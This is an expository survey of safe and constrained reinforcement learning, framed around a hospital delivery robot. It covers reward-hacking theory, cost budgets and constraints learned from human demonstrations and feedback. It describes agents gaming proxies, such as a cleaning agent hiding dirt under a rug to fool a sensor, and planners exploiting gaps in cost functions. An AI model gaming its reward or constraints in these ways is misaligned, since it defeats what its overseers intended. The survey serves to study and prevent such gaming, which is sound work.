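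They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If its owner rewards it only for the attic, it prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 together. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, the robot never prefers a less valuable set of rooms to a more valuable one, provided that it either cleans a room or doesn't.

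That proviso matters because the two-room proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also clean the attic with a probability of 60% and do nothing otherwise. The proxy gives this policy 0.6 and gives cleaning the kitchen 0, but the true values are 0.6 and 1, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the action probabilities can vary a little in every direction. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy visits each situation and takes each action there. If neither condition holds, some small shift in these frequencies raises one reward function's sum and lowers the other's. The result also holds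 for sets restricted to near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies. For a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

The theorem is about rewards, but a cost is the same kind of sum, so the theorem also applies to the negatives of the written cost and the true harm. Unless the written cost and the true harm rank every policy alike, some change of policy lowers the cost and raises the harm, as in the café route example.

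A constraint doesn't need the two rankings to agree, however. It only needs every policy within the written budget to be acceptable. Let $c$ be the written cost and $w$ the true harm in each situation. If $c \ge w$ everywhere, then

$$J_W(\pi) \le J_C(\pi) \le b$$

for every policy within the budget. The hospital could charge for closeness to anyone, including nurses who don't mind it. This cost is hackable, because the robot can lower it by avoiding several nurses and passing close to one patient. But a limit of 2 seconds near anyone still guarantees at most 2 seconds near patients and visitors. The hospital pays for this with slower deliveries. It also has to know which harms belong in $w$, so a cautious cost function protects against bad weights and badly drawn boundaries but not against a hazard that nobody thought of.

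The theorem also limits how much a constraint can help when the reward is faulty. If some policy stays strictly under the budget, small enough changes to its action probabilities keep it there, so the permitted policies contain an open set. A reward that was hackable without the constraint will usually still be hackable within the permitted policies. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also notes that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still hack its reward.

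Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts reversals that training would probably never find, and a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. They also assume a finite number of states. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test, under which hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than a base policy. In its traffic simulation, a policy failed this test by doing worse than typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues. A hospital could use its human porters as the base policy and check whether the robot causes more harm than they do.

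### A cleaning robot with a rug

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) adds a cost to a reward that an agent has already learned to game. The world is a grid of 25 cells with four pieces of dirt and a bin. The agent can move, vacuum up one piece at a time and empty it into the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, and its reading is the proxy reward. The true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

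Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt and got a sensor reading of 24.0 but no true reward. The other used the bin and got nearly the same reading, 23.9, with a true reward of 3.6 out of 4.

An agent trained on the sensor reading for 500 episodes on one fixed layout then found the trick by itself. Its final policy covered two pieces of dirt and put none in the bin. Osei's remedy subtracts a penalty of 2 each time the agent covers dirt, and again if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Covering a piece raises the sensor reading by 1, so with the penalty the agent loses 1 overall for each piece it covers. The agent trained with this penalty covered nothing and put two of the four pieces in the bin. The penalty is fixed during training, so the experiment doesn't test an adjustable multiplier.

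For this grid, Osei proves an exact identity:

$$\text{increase in sensor reading} = \text{dirt in the bin} + \text{cost}$$

Every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the agent's container, and the cost counts the pieces in the last two places. A strict cap of $K$ on the cost would therefore guarantee that the dirt in the bin is at least the increase in the sensor reading minus $K$. This doesn't force the agent to clean, because an idle agent also meets the guarantee by leaving both the bin and the sensor reading unchanged.

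The identity depends on the cost including every trick. If the designer leaves covering out of the cost, the first agent's cost drops from 2 to 0 while the dirt stays under the rugs. Osei knew both tricks and wrote the cost to include them. The designer also needed to know what honest cleaning looks like, because 20 recorded episodes of it supplied half of every training batch for the second agent. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote these recordings, and the agent's true performance fell back towards that of the first agent even with the penalty still in place, so the recordings clearly accounted for much of the improvement. The second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cost.

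The results contain two inconsistencies. Osei writes that the second agent never abandoned dirt, but it had a cost of 1 and covered nothing, so it must have ended the episode carrying a piece. Both agents also finish with a sensor reading of 23, but the reported increases are 2 and 3, which can't both be right if the agents started from the same layout, as the paper describes. The study shows that a cost can remove a known trick on one small map, but it doesn't test a trick the designer had missed.

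### Are constraints easier to specify than rewards?

Ray and colleagues argue for separate constraints partly because of which number the designer has to choose. Their OpenAI post *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car whose designer chooses an acceptable collision rate instead of a penalty per collision.

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) supports this with a navigation task in which an agent must reach a goal while meeting up to three requirements, such as staying out of lava. The experiment covered seven penalty weights for each requirement, so there were 7 combinations for one requirement, 49 for two and 343 for three. The share of combinations that produced a successful policy shrank with each added requirement. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, proposes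 that designers state directly how often an event may occur. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of heating control, where a comfort range is easier to write than a reward that balances comfort against everything else.

These results make a convincing case for using constraints to handle the choice of penalty weights. But in the navigation task, the designers already knew which events mattered and could detect them perfectly. Replacing a penalty with a constraint would not help a designer who had forgotten to include the lava.

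Ray and colleagues propose to address omissions by learning costs from people, which the next section covers. Transferring safety rules between tasks, which they also hope will be possible, doesn't fix omissions, because a transferred rule keeps them. For example, a close-passing rule written for a ward of adults could be reused in a maternity unit and still assign no cost to waking babies.

Critics can argue that a hazard left out of a constraint triggers no warning, and that stronger optimisation will exploit the omission. A hazard left out of the reward is just as hard to see, so the lack of warning is not a reason to prefer rewards. A constraint may still be worse in one respect, because people who see a robot logged as within its safety budget have a reason to stop looking for missing hazards.

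The claim about stronger optimisation is better supported for rewards than for constraints. Skalse and colleagues cite a study by Pan and others in which optimising hand-made proxy rewards led to hacking in 5 of 9 settings. They also describe experiments in which the true reward first rose with the proxy, then collapsed while the proxy kept rising. But they add that, with some care, designers have usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. Parmar argues that agents with world models are better at gaming a specification because they can simulate the consequences of their actions, but his experiments don't test this.

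The more plans a planner samples, the more likely it is to find a gap in the cost function. If one plan in 1,000 exploits a gap, a planner that samples 500 plans has a 39% chance of finding at least one such plan. With 5,000 samples, the chance is over 99%. If that plan earns more reward than the others and the cost function assigns it no cost, the planner will choose it.

A constraint is easier to set than a fixed-weight penalty and somewhat harder to game, but making it cover every relevant harm is no easier. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements usually have a point beyond which lowering the cost brings no useful gain in safety, and the budget marks that point. Once the agent is within its budget, it gains nothing by lowering the written cost further, so it has no reason to look for more loopholes in how the cost is measured, whereas a fixed-weight penalty keeps rewarding each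 reduction. However, the agent still searches for the highest reward within the budget, and it can cause any harm missing from the cost function without using up that budget.

### Finding the fault

A hazard missing from the cost function doesn't change the training signals, so evidence of it has to come from outside that function. Engineers and ward staff can start looking before training by listing whom and what the robot may meet, how each could be harmed, and what cost the function assigns to each case. They can then act out these scenes, or replay recordings, and run the cost function on them. If a harmful scene gets zero cost, the function has an omission or a loophole, and if two scenes with very different injuries get the same cost, the weighting is wrong.

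This hazard analysis needs no trained agent, but it finds only the hazards people think of. Covering dirt was easy to foresee in Osei's grid because the agent has an action called "cover". Blocking the doorway is harder to foresee because the hospital robot has no single action for it and can do it only by combining steering and stopping in a certain way.

A world model lets staff look for such tactics before the robot drives. If the model reconstructs images, they can watch the trained policy's imagined rollouts as video. A small random sample would probably miss a rare tactic, so it makes more sense to start with rollouts that have unusually high reward and zero predicted cost, because exploiting an omission in the constraint can raise reward without adding predicted cost. StressDream's search for bad futures could also help, because it doesn't use the written cost function.

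Reviewers can see only what the model represents, so if visitors vanish from the imagined corridor, reviewers won't object to how the robot treats those visitors. Wang and colleagues warn that even a realistic video may get causes and physics wrong.

Held-out harm measures avoid this problem because they come from the real ward. Ray and colleagues mention earlier test environments that give the agent a visible reward and use a hidden performance function to check whether it did the task safely. Osei's count of dirt in the bin does the same job. Both agents had a sensor reading of 23, and only the count showed that one had cleaned nothing.

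For the hospital, an observer could record startled patients, blocked doors and complaints on a sample of trips, with similar records for human porters as a baseline. Engineers have to keep these records out of training and out of the choice between trained versions of the robot. If they keep the version with the fewest complaints, they are optimising for fewer complaints and may end up with a robot that troubles only patients who can't complain.

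After an incident, the quickest test is to run the cost function on what actually happened. If it returns zero, or a figure far too small for the injury, the specification is wrong. If it returns a cost that fits the injury but the model did not predict it, the fault is in the model. If the model predicted the cost and the robot still went ahead, engineers should check the budget, the multiplier and the planner. Wang and colleagues note that a collision alone cannot show which part failed first. The log therefore has to include the observations, the internal state, the predicted alternatives, the chosen action and the action the robot carried out.

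Ma and colleagues recommend keeping records of near misses and recoveries as well as failures, along with the assumptions that turned out to be false. This matters most when the cost function omits a hazard. If it omits visitors, a near miss with one has zero cost, and an automatic filter for costly events would discard it. Staff therefore need a way to report events that are logged as safe. Once engineers add the missing hazard to the cost function, they can recalculate the cost of old trips to see how long the near misses had been happening, provided that the recordings show where the visitors were.

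## Learning the constraint from demonstrations and human judgements

Near-miss reports can show that a cost function omits something, but someone still has to write the correction. Ray and colleagues hope that an algorithm can instead learn the cost function from people's demonstrations and judgements of behaviour. For example, a nurse could point out a blocked doorway without knowing how to write a formula for one.

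### Inferring a ban from what nobody does

Inverse reinforcement learning works out a reward from the behaviour of someone who presumably maximises it. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning takes the reward as known and works out what the demonstrator was avoiding. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a model of the environment that lacks the constraint, the demonstrator's reward, and a set of demonstrations. They assume that people are efficient but not perfectly so. A trajectory $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ then has the probability

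$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)} \;\text{ if the constraint } C \text{ allows } \xi, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

where $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all the allowed trajectories. Forbidding a trajectory that nobody took makes $Z(C)$ smaller and the recorded trajectories more probable. The best single ban therefore removes the trajectories that people would most likely have taken, without removing any that they did take.

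Suppose the hospital has recordings of ten porters, who all took the main corridor, which takes 2 minutes. According to the map, the route through the day room takes 1 minute and the one through the basement takes 6. The reward is minus the time in minutes. If the porters could go anywhere, each would have a 73% chance of choosing the day room, and the chance that all ten chose the main corridor would be about 2 in a million. Banning the day room raises that chance to 83%, and banning the basement as well raises it to 100%.

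Maximising likelihood alone therefore leads to forbidding everything that nobody did. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one ban at a time, starting with the most informative, and stopping when the next one barely improves the fit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes penalising the size of the constraint set instead, with a weight the designer has to choose. With the stopping threshold Scobee and Sastry prefer, the algorithm would ban the day room and leave the basement open. The basement route is so slow that porters would avoid it whether or not the hospital allowed it. If a new lift later makes it the quickest way, the robot will start to use it, even if the porters had been told to keep out.

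The ban on the day room is uncertain too, because it depends on the assumed reward. The day room may have heavy doors that the map doesn't show.

| Explanation | Chance that all ten porters take the main corridor |
|---|---|
| The day room takes 1 minute and porters may use it | 0.0002% |
| The day room takes 1 minute and the hospital forbids it | 83% |
| The day room takes 6 minutes and porters may use it | 70% |

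The last two explanations fit the recordings almost equally well, and more recordings of the same kind would help distinguish them only slowly. An engineer would learn more by timing the walk or asking a porter.

Both problems affect Scobee and Sastry's experiments. In a simulated grid, their algorithm missed a forbidden diagonal move because the demonstrators had no reason to make it. In another experiment, they learned the reward from people crossing a floor with no obstacle, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the same floor. The algorithm found the obstacle but also forbade three free squares of floor. The algorithm also assumes that every demonstration respects the constraint, so a single porter who cuts through the day room would stop it from learning the ban.

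*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on the same likelihood. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* describes the resulting algorithm as more scalable, but notes that the algorithm still needs to know the demonstrators' reward function.

### Demonstrators with different goals

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* removes this requirement with a method called CoCoRL. It summarises each demonstrated policy by a few averages, called features, which for the hospital might be the seconds per trip spent near patients and near visitors. If every cost is a weighted sum of the features, a mixture of two safe policies has a cost between theirs, so the mixture is safe too. CoCoRL accepts every mixture of the demonstrated policies and rejects everything else. It then converts the boundary of this set into cost functions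 and budgets, which any CMDP algorithm can use with a new reward.

For example, one porter spends 1 second near patients and 4 near visitors, and another spends 3 and 0. CoCoRL accepts a policy that spends 2 and 2, halfway between them. It rejects one that spends 1 and 1, even though that policy spends less time near both groups, because the demonstrations are consistent with a rule that staff must spend a minimum amount of time near people. The paper proves that this caution is unavoidable, since for any policy that CoCoRL rejects, some combination of rewards and constraints would make all the demonstrations optimal and that policy unsafe.

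CoCoRL stayed safe in simulated grids, while none of the methods based on inverse reinforcement learning did, including one that was given the true rewards. Those methods express the constraint as a penalty in the reward, which fails here for the same reason as in the coin-toss example. In a driving simulator, CoCoRL learned from cars turning left and right at a junction and then drove safely straight ahead. It needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. When it found no acceptable policy, it fell back on a controller that stopped before the junction and received no reward.

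An algorithm generated all of these driving demonstrations, and the features already included crashing and leaving the road. CoCoRL can learn how much weight to give each feature, but it can't learn a separate limit for visitors if nobody lists them as a feature. A designer who would forget visitors when writing a cost function could also forget them when listing features.

### Marking stretches of behaviour as unsafe

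Demonstrations show only what people do, so they give little information about how bad the alternatives are. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) let the agent act and ask an evaluator to judge the result. Their method, RLSF, assumes that the reward and the budget are known and that each step is either safe or unsafe. The evaluator watches a whole trajectory, then reviews it in segments and marks a segment unsafe if any step in it is unsafe.

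The difficulty is to work out which step was to blame. Let $p(s,a)$ be the learned probability that an action in a given state is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so its probability of being safe is the product of theirs. Over a long segment this product collapses. If each of 500 steps is 98% likely to be safe, the product is about 0.00004, and training becomes unstable. RLSF therefore uses a surrogate loss, which gives every step the label of its segment:

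$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{segments}} \Big[\, y \sum_t \log p(s_t,a_t) + (1-y)\sum_t \log\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a safe segment and 0 for an unsafe one. The best solution is a simple count:

$$p^*(s,a) = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)}{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a) + n_{\text{unsafe}}(s,a)}$$

where $n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ count how often the step occurs in segments of each kind. RLSF assigns a cost of 1 wherever $p^*$ is below one half, and 0 elsewhere.

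Suppose the hospital robot waits for the lift in 40 labelled segments, and in 25 of them it passes too close to a patient once the doors open. Waiting is harmless, but its $p^*$ is $15/40$, or 0.375, so it gets a cost of 1. The close pass occurs only in unsafe segments and always gets a cost of 1. With correct labels, RLSF can therefore overstate cost but not understate it, so a policy that meets the budget by the learned cost also meets it by the evaluator's own standard. As with the cautious cost function of the previous section, the robot may be too careful, in this case around lifts.

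The proof also requires that every state appears in the labelled data. To cover more states without exhausting the evaluator, RLSF has the evaluator label a trajectory only if it contains enough unfamiliar states. With about 1,950 labelled trajectories, this worked better than random or uncertainty-based selection with 2,000.

Chirra and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with the learned cost and compared it with the best run that used the true cost. In the PointGoal task, the run with the learned cost reached a reward of 24.7 at a cost of 35.1, within the budget of 40. The run with the true cost reached 26.2 at a cost of 34.2. In a second task, the Point robot circles inside a boundary, and the evaluator gave one label per episode. With the learned cost, the reward was 36.4 instead of 45.3, and the robot was out of bounds in 1.9% of steps instead of 0.4%. A cost learned from the Point robot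 also worked for the four-legged Doggo, because it didn't use sensor readings that describe the robot's own body.

The good result on PointGoal needed labels that take a lot of work to produce. Contact with a small obstacle is so brief that Chirra and colleagues used single-step segments for the Goal and Push tasks. A script, rather than human evaluators, generated the labels from the true cost function. The experiments therefore show that RLSF can recover a cost that has already been written, but not that it can learn one from the labels of tired or distracted people.

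For an agent with a world model, engineers could use the learned cost instead of the written rule to label the recorded trips used to train the cost head.

### Judging a crash that never happened

To mark a crash as unsafe, someone has to see one. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, let people watch crashes inside the world model instead. Their method, DROPJ, has four steps:

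1. Train a world model on recorded trips that have no reward or cost labels.
2. Let a person drive inside the model for a few minutes and cause some accidents on purpose.
3. Show the person pairs of short clips from these drives and ask whether each clip is safe. If both are, ask which one is better.
4. Train a reward model on the answers, and let a planner choose actions by simulating their results in the world model.

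The reward model has to predict the person's choice. With $\hat{R}_1$ and $\hat{R}_2$ as the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the probability of preferring the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}_1}}{e^{\hat{R}_1} + e^{\hat{R}_2}}$$

If the first clip is better but both are safe, the target probability is 0.75, which corresponds to a difference in reward of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. If the first is safe and the second is not, the target is 1, which no finite difference reaches, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. If both are unsafe, the target is 0.5. Kazantzidis and colleagues call the safety answer a justification. Their proof shows only that safety answers have a stronger influence on training when the model is uncertain. They present it as a proof that justifications make the reward model put safety first, but it guarantees nothing about the finished agent.

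In a racing game where driving on the grass was the unsafe event, a conventional agent spent about 50,000 steps on the grass while it learned. DROPJ spent none, because all its training took place in the world model. After 500 comparisons, which took a person about 66 minutes, it also drove on the grass significantly less than agents trained on preferences without justifications. The tradeoff was slower driving in corners and a lower score.

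An earlier method, ReQueST, also collects judgements on imagined behaviour. As Kazantzidis and colleagues describe it, an optimiser searches the world model for the most informative clips, a person labels them, the reward model is retrained, and the search repeats. In their version of ReQueST, each 50-step clip took over three minutes to generate, so a person who labelled 75 clips waited about four hours. DROPJ's main gain was a shorter wait, because a person could produce enough clips in five minutes of driving inside the model. To compare only the source of the clips, they used ReQueST's type of label for both methods. The person's clips were more varied and led to a somewhat better score, but the difference was only weakly significant and time on the grass didn't improve.

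By judging imagined crashes, hospital staff can mark a manoeuvre as unsafe before a robot tries it near patients, and they can stage rare events as often as they like. They could drive the imagined robot into a doorway, park it there and mark the clip as unsafe, which would close the loophole in the written cost. But the world model has to be able to predict what a crash looks like, so Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend recording past failures or harmless substitutes, such as a vehicle that stops gently against foam or a robot that drops plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. People also have to recognise when the model is wrong, and the labellers skipped some clips because they contained obvious hallucinations.

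DROPJ has no separate cost or budget, so the designer must again choose penalty weights. In a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, the designer sets a target probability for avoiding each kind of harm. When the target was 1 for grass and 0.95 for potholes, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes, and swapping the targets had the opposite effect. Lowering the target for avoiding collisions also increased pothole hits, because collisions pushed the car into potholes. A ward manager could not tell from such weights how many accidents were acceptable. It would probably be better to train a cost on the answers about whether each clip is safe, as in RLSF, and to keep the preferences for the reward.

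### Recognising a spill

Some harms are easy to see but hard to write as a formula. If the hospital robot carries an open cup of liquid medicine, a rule about spilling would have to describe how the liquid moves. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) instead train a small classifier on labelled images. It gives the world model's internal state $z$ a score $\ell(z)$, which is positive for safe images and negative for failures.

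By the time a spill is visible, it is too late to prevent it. The method therefore also learns a value that looks ahead:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

where $z'$ is the next state that the world model predicts after action $a$. The value is the worst score the robot will encounter if it does its best from now on. Suppose the robot has braked hard and the medicine is still in the cup, so $\ell(z)$ is 0.6. If even the best action leads to a state with a value of $-0.3$, then $V(z)$ is $-0.3$, and a spill is inevitable although the image looks fine.

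A safety filter uses the learned value to choose between two policies. The robot follows its usual policy as long as the predicted next state has a value above a small margin. Otherwise, it switches to a second policy trained to maximise $V$. The filter has no budget or multiplier because it is meant to keep the robot out of failure states entirely. It also works with any policy, including a person with a joystick.

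Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a real robot arm that lifts an open bag of Skittles. They recorded 1,300 trajectories, including 150 in which the arm spilled Skittles, and labelled the failures by hand. A policy trained on bad examples spilled in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled in 4, and in 3 of those it lost a single Skittle. The filter didn't interfere with a good policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it.

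In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. Each method had 50 attempts:

| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 with a penalty in the reward | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Filter based on estimated risk, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Filter based on estimated risk, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
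| Nakamura and colleagues' filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Nakamura and colleagues present the risk-based filter as a CMDP method. The filter learns the discounted probability of failure and overrides actions for which it exceeds a limit, but it has no Lagrange multiplier and doesn't train the task policy. The comparison therefore gives little indication of how SafeDreamer would perform. A designer could test SafeDreamer by using the same classifier as a cost head, with a cost of 1 for each state it marks as a failure.

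The filter depends on the world model as much as on the labels. It still worked when the Skittles bag or the table changed colour, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer and held sweets of a different weight. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the system recognised the new bags but predicted their movement wrongly. If so, the error was in the world model, and better labels wouldn't fix it.

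### The same idea in language models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2024), a method for training chatbots on human feedback, combines a learned cost with a Lagrange multiplier. People compare pairs of answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness, and mark each answer as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model. The harmlessness comparisons and the safety marks train a cost model, and its average prediction determines how the multiplier changes.

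The safety marks are important because comparisons only rank the answers. If a person prefers one answer to another, both may be harmless or both may be dreadful. The marks set the cost model's zero point, which gives a limit on cost a meaning. A hospital that asked its staff only which of two clips was safer would also lack a zero point. However, people who judge a chatbot read the answer itself, whereas people who judge an imagined rollout rely on the world model's prediction of what the robot's actions would cause.

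### Examples, errors and the choice of judges

Learning a constraint avoids having to put a recognisable harm into words, which helps with spills and blocked doorways. But someone still has to set the budget, unless it comes from the demonstrators' behaviour as in CoCoRL. The learned rule is also reliable only near the examples. A learned cost can rest on a poor proxy, just as a written one can. In the racing game, DROPJ coped when either the grass or the road changed colour, but drove much worse when both did. Kazantzidis and colleagues think the reward model had learned to stay on grey and avoid green, a proxy nobody would have found in the network's weights without such a test.

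Labeling errors matter most when they concern safety. When Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, DROPJ's score fell only slightly. When they corrupted answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, DROPJ showed some resistance up to 10% corruption and broke down beyond 15%. RLSF's count works like a majority vote, so it can tolerate an evaluator who occasionally misses a close pass. If evaluators overlook a hazard more than half the time, RLSF assigns that hazard a cost of zero, and its guarantee of never understating cost no longer holds.

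Two people can disagree about whether a clip is safe without either making an error. A second person answered DROPJ's 600 questions, and Kazantzidis and colleagues report that the first and second person disagreed on 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip. That figure leaves out 32 pairs that one of them judged and the other skipped, often because the case was debatable. Counting those as disagreements raises it to 12%. The second person treated driving at the very edge of the road as mostly safe, and the car trained on those answers went near the edge slightly more often.

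On the ward, the equivalent of the edge of the road is the closest the robot may acceptably come to a person. Nurses who work beside the robot every day may accept a gap that frightens a patient on crutches, and recordings of porters contain the porters' habits, including any that patients dislike. More labels from the same group would make the learned cost match that group's standard more accurately, but would not add anyone else's standard. The hospital therefore has to decide whom to ask before it collects any labels, and how to combine the answers if they conflict.

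## Taking the constraint from laws and technical standards

A hospital that can't decide whose judgement to use might look for an existing rule. Legislatures and standards committees have worked for years on how much risk a machine may impose on people. A few of their rules contain numbers that an engineer can put into a cost function almost directly. For most of the rules, someone else still has to choose the number, or even the quantity to measure.

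### From a pain threshold to a speed limit

ISO/TS 15066 is a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that work beside people. It limits the force and pressure a robot may apply to each part of the body. For the thigh and knee, the force limit in slow, sustained contact is 220 newtons, about the weight of a 22-kilogram load.

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the limits to measurements of pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. Earlier German recommendations on acceptable forces supplied other values. Both sources covered only slow contact. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification doubles the limits because tissue tolerates a brief load better.

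A robot needs to know before a collision how fast it may go, so the specification converts force into speed. It treats the tissue as a spring of stiffness $k$ between two masses, the robot $m_R$ and the body part $m_H$. When the spring is fully compressed, both masses move at the same speed, and the kinetic energy they have lost is stored in the spring:

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R + m_H}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

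For the thigh and knee, the specification gives a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 75 kg. If the loaded hospital robot weighs 100 kg, $\mu$ is about 43 kg. With the doubled force limit of 440 newtons, the highest permitted impact speed is 0.30 metres per second, about a quarter of walking pace.

The simplest cost, 1 for each impact above that speed, would stay at zero until the collision. A cost that applies earlier is more useful:

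$$c_t = \begin{cases} \max\big(0,\; (v_t/0.30)^2 - 1\big) & \text{if a person is within the stopping distance} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $v_t$ is the robot's speed, and the squared ratio compares the energy of a possible impact with the permitted energy. With a reaction time of half a second and braking of 1 m/s², the robot needs 1.3 metres to stop from 1.2 m/s. If it passes 1.1 metres from a patient on crutches at that speed, the cost is now 15 per second, whereas the old one-metre rule gave zero. The cost is zero when the robot creeps past a patient who has waved it through. The new rule applies to any person, so it also covers visitors.

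The formula still gives no penalty for parking in a doorway, but it can penalise a parked robot when someone walks into it. Strictly, $v$ is the speed of the robot relative to the person, so if a patient walks into a stationary robot at a normal pace, $v$ is four times the limit. Zanella and colleagues raise a similar case and ask what a robot could do to remain "safe" when someone runs into it. Using the robot's own speed avoids this problem, but it understates the impact when the robot and the person are moving towards each other.

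### How far to trust the number

*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) reports that most limits in ISO/TS 15066 are preliminary. The Mainz study supports the pressure limits for a fairly sharp part that clamps the body. The limits for blunt contact, which probably include the 220-newton limit, were unverified estimates from older literature.

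To get better values, Behrens and colleagues tested 112 people at 28 places on the body. To test impacts, they swung a weighted pendulum a little faster each time until the person reported pain. Men and women had different thresholds in some regions, so one limit can't protect both groups equally. The study's physicians ruled out testing the neck muscle because it was too dangerous.

The choice of percentile also matters. According to *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, the usual representative value is the third quartile of the measured thresholds. Three-quarters of the subjects feel pain at or below that value, so a robot operating at such a limit would slightly hurt most of the people it touches. The study's own pain-onset values were lower than the limits in the specification. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a trial with 37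 people, found that results vary considerably between studies because the contact conditions differ.

None of this research covers frail patients, and the Mainz subjects were healthy. Pain is also only one of the harms that matter on a ward. A robot pushing steadily at 0.25 m/s is within the speed limit but could still make someone on crutches fall.

These rules also don't cover the hospital robot. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the revised ISO 10218-2, includes most of ISO/TS 15066. Its contact limits are in Annex M, an informative annex that offers guidance but sets no requirements. The standard excludes healthcare, service robots in places open to the public, the movement of robots on mobile platforms, and any site that people other than working adults can enter. ISO (2016) notes that the principles of ISO/TS 15066 can be useful for other kinds of robot. The hospital may therefore use the number,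 but it can't cite the standard as proof that the number is right for its patients.

### Driving formulas with open parameters

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, turns rules of careful driving into formulas. The best known gives the smallest safe gap behind another car:

$$d_{\min} = \max\Big(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2\beta_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\beta_f}\Big)$$

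The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at up to $\beta_f$, and that the rear car may accelerate at $a$ during its response time $\rho$ before braking at $\beta_r$ or harder. Under these assumptions, the rear car can stop without a collision if the gap is at least $d_{\min}$.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 3$ m/s² and $\beta_f = 8$ m/s². If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs a gap of 43 metres, but if it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs only 24 metres. The formula is exact, but changing the rear car's braking rate nearly halves the required gap, and RSS leaves the parameters for regulators to set.

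IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the assumptions a safety model must make about other road users in common situations, such as how hard they may brake or how quickly they may change direction. It doesn't prescribe values for these assumptions, so a manufacturer can follow the standard and still choose a gap that another manufacturer would consider reckless.

If another driver cuts in and the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the car behind is not at fault, and RSS requires it to respond properly, which in this case means braking at the stated rate. The cost should therefore apply when the car fails to respond properly. Assigning a cost of 1 to every second in which the gap is below $d_{\min}$ would change the rule by penalizing the car even while it brakes as required. A world model that predicts distances and speeds would provide everything the formula for $d_{\min}$ needs, but the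 agent's state would also have to retain who created the gap and when.

### Making "careful and competent" measurable

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles meant to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and make the roads safer overall. The Department for Transport published a draft of the statement on 17 June 2026 in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026).

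The draft sets the standard at the level of a careful and competent driver and adds ten principles. Vehicles should, for example, obey traffic law, respond to hazards proactively, adapt to the weather and behave predictably. An earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving. People in the department's public workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous but could readily describe how such a driver behaves.

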